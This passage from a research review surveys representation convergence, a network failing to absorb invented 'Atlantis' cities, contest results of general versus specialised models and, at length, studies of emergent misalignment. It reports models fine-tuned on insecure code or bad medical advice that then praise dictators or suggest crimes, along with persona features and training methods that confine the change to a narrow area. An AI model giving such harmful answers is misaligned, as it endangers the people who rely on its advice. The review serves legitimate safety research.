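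CKA can be high for reasons unrelated to learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that language models with random weights are more alike than trained ones, which suggests that shared architecture accounts for part of the similarity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes earlier work in which the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared once researchers corrected for the scores of randomly paired inputs. Neither problem explains the increase Park found, because all of Park's networks had the same architecture and size.

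The number of training steps doesn't explain the convergence either, since every run used 42 million examples. But each task had its own million distinct examples, which the network saw repeatedly, so a two-task network saw twice as many different examples as a one-task network, each half as often. Park attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more varied examples.

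Networks became able to learn the crossing task when they were also trained on any other task. Park suggests that the other task gives the network a map that it can use for the crossing task, much as simple parity tasks helped networks learn a composite parity task.

### New cities in the wrong place

If a network uses one map for all its tasks, it should be able to use what it learns about a city from one task in the others. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, together called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 examples of a single task involving them. The fine-tuning data also included some of the original examples so that the network wouldn't forget the old cities.

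After fine-tuning on angles, the network could use the new cities to a considerable extent in all the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. The distance examples did contain enough information to locate the new cities, since a city's distances from three others that don't lie on one line determine its position on a flat map.

Park then fine-tuned the network on pairs of tasks. When a pair included distance, the network often did worse on a question than after the better of the two single-task runs, although one would expect it to do about as well. In those cases, adding correct information about the new cities made the network less able to use them.

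Park fitted a linear readout of the coordinates on 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to the new cities in Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning had included distance, because the network had stored the new cities outside the shared map. A network trained on Atlantis from the start placed it correctly, so the location itself wasn't the problem. A network with about four times as many parameters showed the same harm from fine-tuning on distance, so a lack of capacity wasn't the problem either.

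Park calls distance a *divergent* task because networks trained on it alone had representations unlike those from other tasks. Across all the tasks, the similarity between two tasks' representations partly predicted how well new cities carried over from one to the other. But distance was the only clearly divergent task, so some other property of it could explain the result. The experiment does show that a network can answer many kinds of question from one shared map and still fail to add new facts to it.

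### Specialists and generalists in contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of the company's general models with one specialised for programming contests. o1 is a general model that reasons at length before answering. o1-ioi is o1 with further training on programming and a hand-built strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The strategy generates 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, groups those that behave alike and ranks the groups to decide what to submit. o3 is a later general model without such a strategy.

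| System | Rating on the contest site CodeForces | IOI 2024, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | not given |
| o1-ioi without the strategy | 1,807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi with the strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 396 |

All the IOI scores use the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, and a gold medal required about 360 points. o3 had learned its own checking method. Before submitting a fast program, it often wrote a slow but simple one and compared the two programs' answers.

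The result shows that training can replace hand-built strategies, but it does not show that the breadth of o3's training explains its higher score, because o3 was trained with far more computing power than o1, and the version that took the IOI test also had newer training data. The specialist did better than o1, the general model it was built from. Extra training on programming raised o1's rating by 134 points, and the hand-built strategy added another 407.

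Hand-built strategies also work with general models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*) built a strategy around the general model gpt-oss-120b and reached the gold-medal standard at IOI 2025.

Specialised models did very well in programming contests in 2026. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-3-Nano, a general model, on contest problems. This raised its single-attempt score at IOI 2025 from 21.7% to 48.5% of the points, ahead of the 45.5% scored by Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general model that uses about 18 times as many parameters for each token. Under the contestants' time and submission limits, a specialised version of Ultra scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems, while the best human scored 498.27.

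These specialists began as general models and learned mainly from solutions written by other general models. The version of Ultra used at IOI 2026 learned from GLM-5.2. With a single attempt at IOI 2025, GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% and the specialised Ultra scored 59.4%. Specialising improved each model over its starting point, but the specialists didn't beat the strongest general model on single attempts.

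General models now score as high as specialised systems on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems in 2024. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot all scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 problems, as did the specialised mathematics system from the start-up Axiom Math. Because all these systems got full marks, the 2026 scores can't be used to tell which approach is better.

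### What would isolate breadth

A fair test would compare two systems that have the same size, computing power and amount of training on the target skill, and that differ only in what else they learned. None of these comparisons comes close to meeting those conditions, because a newer general model usually has more of all three, and a specialised one usually starts from an already trained general model.

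Longpre and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. For each of eight languages, they trained one two-billion-parameter model from scratch on that language alone and fine-tuned a multilingual model of the same size on it. The multilingual model was better at first, but the single-language model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. This happened even though the comparison didn't count the computing power already spent on the multilingual model. They don't explain why. For these models, training on many languages first helped most when there was little time or text for the target language.

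The commercial success of general models is also weak evidence about what gradient descent favours. Developers choose the mixture of tasks, and gradient descent only lowers the loss on that mixture. Developers also have reasons to build one model for many uses, such as sharing its cost among many customers. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for human-like systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware, which could make models more alike regardless of what training favours.

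Developers could also choose narrower mixtures. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training many restricted systems that together offer the abilities of a general one, because this would weaken the pressure on each system to learn a general search procedure. Huh and colleagues accept that such systems might not converge, since a shortcut may be more efficient than an accurate representation of the world for a system trained on only one task.

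## Fine-tuning on harmful advice: why the broad change is easier to learn

Training a language model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour far outside that subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*, using "misaligned" to mean harmful or malicious.

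The share of misaligned answers depended on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to a wider set of 48 were. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and did not appear when the training data presented the same kind of code as teaching material. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seemed to matter more than the code itself. Nadaf could not reproduce that difference in the written answers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which gave a few misaligned answers after training on either version of the data.

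Such data fit at least two policies: giving harmful answers in general, or giving them only to the kind of question in the training set. The general solution is unwanted here, whereas in most of the experiments described so far it was the one the researchers hoped for.

### Forcing a narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this choice in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (released in 2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They fine-tuned a 48-layer language model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

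Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the change to medicine. The model became broadly misaligned even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. When it made up a twelfth, general misalignment fell to zero, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was to penalise changes elsewhere directly. The loss then had the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta)$$

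The first term is the usual loss on the D medical examples. KL<sub>j</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence on example j, one of M examples from other subjects such as finance. It measures how far the fine-tuned model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's, and is zero if they haven't changed. β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. So the model could represent the narrow policy, but ordinary training did not lead to it.

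A weaker penalty sometimes only appeared to work. Some models trained this way gave no misaligned answers at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made. These models had learned the broad solution, but too weakly for it to affect their answers.

Training repeatedly on a few examples could also produce a narrow change. This took about four examples with the smaller of two fine-tuning modules and 15 to 25 with the larger. The resulting models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin, so they had probably learned something closer to the particular examples than to a policy about medicine.

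### Efficiency and stability

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared matched pairs of broad and narrow models to find out why training tends to produce the broad solution. For each model, they left the original weights unchanged and trained one of three small additions to a single middle layer. The simplest was a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's internal state. The other two were low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product is added to the layer's weights.

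They measured efficiency by scaling each trained addition by a range of factors and recording the loss on the medical examples at each resulting norm. The broad solution's lowest loss was below the narrow one's, and it typically reached it at a smaller norm. Efficiency favours the general rule in modular addition too, but here the broad solution also fits the training data better.

The broad solution also changed the model's word probabilities about twice as much as the narrow one did, even on medical questions. The researchers suggest that misalignment may correspond to a direction in the model's internal state that has an unusually strong effect on later layers. If so, a small change in that direction would have a large effect on the model's output.

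For the stability test, they replaced part of each trained addition x with random noise y at right angles to it:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon\,y$$

If x is (5, 0), y is (0, 5) and ε is 0.6, the result is (4, 3), which still has length 5. The test therefore changes the direction of the addition without changing its size. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level and in all three set-ups.

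The researchers then removed the penalty from the narrow models and continued training on the medical examples. Both the steering vectors and the adapters returned to the broad solution. This is the most convincing of the tests because it shows that gradient descent moves away from the narrow solution when only the medical loss remains. A higher loss in the narrow models would be weak evidence on its own, since training under an extra penalty can be expected to make a model fit the medical examples somewhat less well. Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made it narrow, but that is unsurprising because the penalty pushes hard in that direction.

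### Why a condition might be costly

It is not obvious why the broad policy should fit the medical data better, since every training question is medical and the narrow policy also calls for bad advice on all of them. One hypothesis, raised in discussion of the work, is that the narrow policy has to hedge between good and bad advice because it depends on whether a question is medical, and the model is rarely completely certain of that. A question about jaw pain, for example, might count as medical or dental.

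Suppose a model that always gives bad advice assigns a probability of 0.9 to the training answer. A conditional model does the same when it takes the question to be medical, but otherwise gives that answer a probability of only 0.01. If it is 95% sure that the question is medical, the two cases average out to

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.8555$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.105 for the unconditional model and 0.156 for the conditional one. These numbers are invented, but they show that a little uncertainty can raise the loss by almost half.

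Outright mistakes would raise the loss even more. Suppose the conditional model gives the training answer a probability of 0.95 on 19 questions out of 20, but misclassifies the twentieth as non-medical and gives it 0.01. Its average loss is 0.279, much worse than the unconditional model's, even though it does better on 19 of the questions, because cross-entropy is very high for confident errors.

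One objection to the hedging hypothesis is that language models recognise medical questions very well. A model could also treat every doubtful case as medical, which would add almost nothing to the training loss and would not change its answers about politics or dinner guests. If the hypothesis is right, a narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice when a question is less clearly medical. Until researchers test this, hedging is a plausible explanation for the higher loss. The larger norm may have a simpler cause, since the model has to represent the condition as well as the bad advice.

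### A character learned in pretraining

Hedging doesn't explain why bad medical advice and praise for dictators should be linked. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues propose in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the link forms during pretraining, when a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. OpenAI's shorter account of the same research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives an example. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

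The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most and added each one to the original model's internal state to see whether it caused misaligned answers.

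The feature with the strongest effect responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well in the model trained on bad legal advice. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

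On this account, strengthening the persona makes the bad advice in the training data more likely and so lowers the loss. The same feature also changes answers on other subjects. Pretraining has already built most of this broad solution, so fine-tuning doesn't have to build it from scratch.

Results from reinforcement learning fit this explanation. Rewarding wrong answers in one subject produced broad misalignment, even though the model received only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a written example. This suggests that the model already had a representation that was easy to strengthen. Loss of safety training does not fully explain the misalignment, because a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became just as misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

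The effect also doesn't depend on training answers written by another model, which might carry hidden traces of that model's instructions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers led to broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers did too, though to a lesser degree. The result for upvoted answers is harder to explain by a malicious persona.

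Nadaf tested more directly whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He ran the untouched Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses, preceded by a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in the model's internal state between the two prompts defined a small set of directions, which were similar for four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

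With those directions removed, the model didn't learn the narrow policy either, and its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.90 to zero. The broad solution may therefore be the only one this kind of fine-tuning can easily reach. However, Nadaf used the same alignment ratings to measure the narrow and the broad behaviour, so anything that improved all the answers would have lowered both. The experiment also covered only one model.

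In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four open models to their likely origins. Among a million web documents from a pretraining collection, those most closely associated with the features described villains, domination and harmful agents. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned.

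A persona that is easy to strengthen should also be easy to weaken. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Misaligned answers almost disappeared after about 120 examples. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well. So broad generalisation from narrow data can also restore good behaviour.

### How broad the change is

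Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour unevenly, although the word "persona" may suggest a complete change of character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal state to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The further a prompt was from that data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering.

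They compared this with models that had only been instructed to be evil. On a broader set of prompts, the correlation averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the instructed ones. Fine-tuning evidently does not switch on one evil character for every prompt. A persona feature could still cause the harmful answers if prompts that resemble the training data activate it more strongly. For the advice datasets, the prompts closest to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to be harmful, so similarity may not explain the whole correlation.

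The format of the training data also matters. When Li and colleagues reformatted several datasets without changing their content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Bad medical advice, for instance, had much less effect when it was written as computer code. They also found that the internal directions linked to misalignment in models trained on medical advice were similar to those in models trained on financial advice but almost unrelated to those in models trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a medical-advice model even raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

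This is strong evidence against the idea that every dataset strengthens a single misalignment direction. The broad solution generalises across conversational questions that resemble the training data in some way, and it becomes less reliable as the resemblance weakens.

### Model size and length of training

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is far from universal and largely avoidable. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They counted a model as misaligned if its completions of 240 neutral sentence openings were significantly worse than the copy's. They also checked the models every few steps during training to see whether the models learned to write insecure code before becoming broadly misaligned.

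Only two models were misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In the affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment. The researchers conclude that the broad change results from training for too long.

This seems to contradict the finding that a narrow solution requires a special penalty. But Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, with very different results:

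| Result | Insecure code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | 2 of 12 in both runs, 3 more in one run | 12 of 12 |
| Average share of task learned before misalignment appeared | 93% | 38.6% |
| Cases avoidable by stopping early with at least 90% of the task learned | 5 of 7 | none |
| Correlation between model size and misalignment | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The two studies largely agree on medical advice, and the results differ mainly by the kind of training data. With medical advice, ordinary training caused broad changes in the models well before they had finished learning the task, and stopping early did not produce a good narrow solution.

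Part of that difference comes from the test. Many of its sentence openings concern harm and safety, as does reckless medical advice, so some of the "broad" misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore also used a test of truthfulness that overlaps less with the medical data. Only 7 of the 12 models became less truthful, and in 4 of the 6 cases they analysed, stopping training early prevented this while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

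The hedging hypothesis suggests another reason. Programming requests look different from ordinary conversation, so a model can be almost certain when a condition such as "only when writing code" applies. Medical questions look much more like other requests for advice. Such a condition should therefore carry little penalty for code and more for medicine, which would also explain why bad advice has less effect when it is written as code. This explanation fits the results, but none of the experiments measured the models' confidence in such a condition.

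It is less clear why large models trained on code become misaligned later in training. Further training may replace a narrow solution with a more efficient broad one, as in grokking. Betley and colleagues had already suggested this parallel. Testing this explanation would require measuring the loss at different norms before and after the change, as Soligo, Turner and colleagues did for medical advice.

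An early checkpoint may also be less narrow than it looks. A difference too small to be statistically significant can still be real. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers in their test. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early version of one large model, Qwen3-235B, responded much like the fully trained version, but the early version of the other, DeepSeek-V3.1, did no worse than the copy trained on secure code.

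The evidence that only very large models are susceptible is also limited to insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports broad misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters after training on harmful advice. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned after this training, compared with 6% after training on insecure code.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relation between a model's size and how much its behaviour worsened on questions outside the subject of the training data. They scored the increase in eight kinds of bad behaviour from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible result. The average was highest for a 14-billion-parameter model, at 0.57, and was 0.31 for one with 70 billion. They tested no larger models, so they could not check whether something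 changes above 200 billion. Training on insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original work, which agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's results for models of this size.

The two newest models in the comparison changed least, and one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, had a score of only 0.001. The researchers suggest that their fine-tuning method had less effect on this model because it did not alter the parts that pass information between words in 48 of its 64 layers. They ran training only once for each combination of model and dataset, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs.

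The size of each training step may matter to developers as much as the number of steps. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code with a step size 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment, while the model still learned 97.7% of the task.

### Searching for another solution

Ordinary training might also reach a narrow solution if it took a different path. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a solution by varying how the step size changed while they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Their learning schedules reduced the step size smoothly, reset it partway through, or raised and lowered it in cycles.

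They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better answers to general questions. Such a pair would suggest that the better run had found a different solution. With only 24 questions, the largest gap in alignment scores was about 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, the gap shrank to about four points or less, so most of the apparent difference came from the small number of questions. In general, models with lower training loss were more misaligned.

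This is consistent with the experiments on medical advice, where the narrow solution had a higher training loss than the broad one, so a search for better behaviour at an equal or lower loss would have missed it. Changing the schedule also affects only the route training takes, while the penalty on changes elsewhere alters which solution has the lowest total loss. Zhang and colleagues accept that their runs may all have ended in the same region of weights, or in different regions that lead to the same misalignment. They searched with only one model and one dataset, so other routes to a narrow solution may exist, particularly for training data such as code, where models can learn most of the task before the broad change appears.
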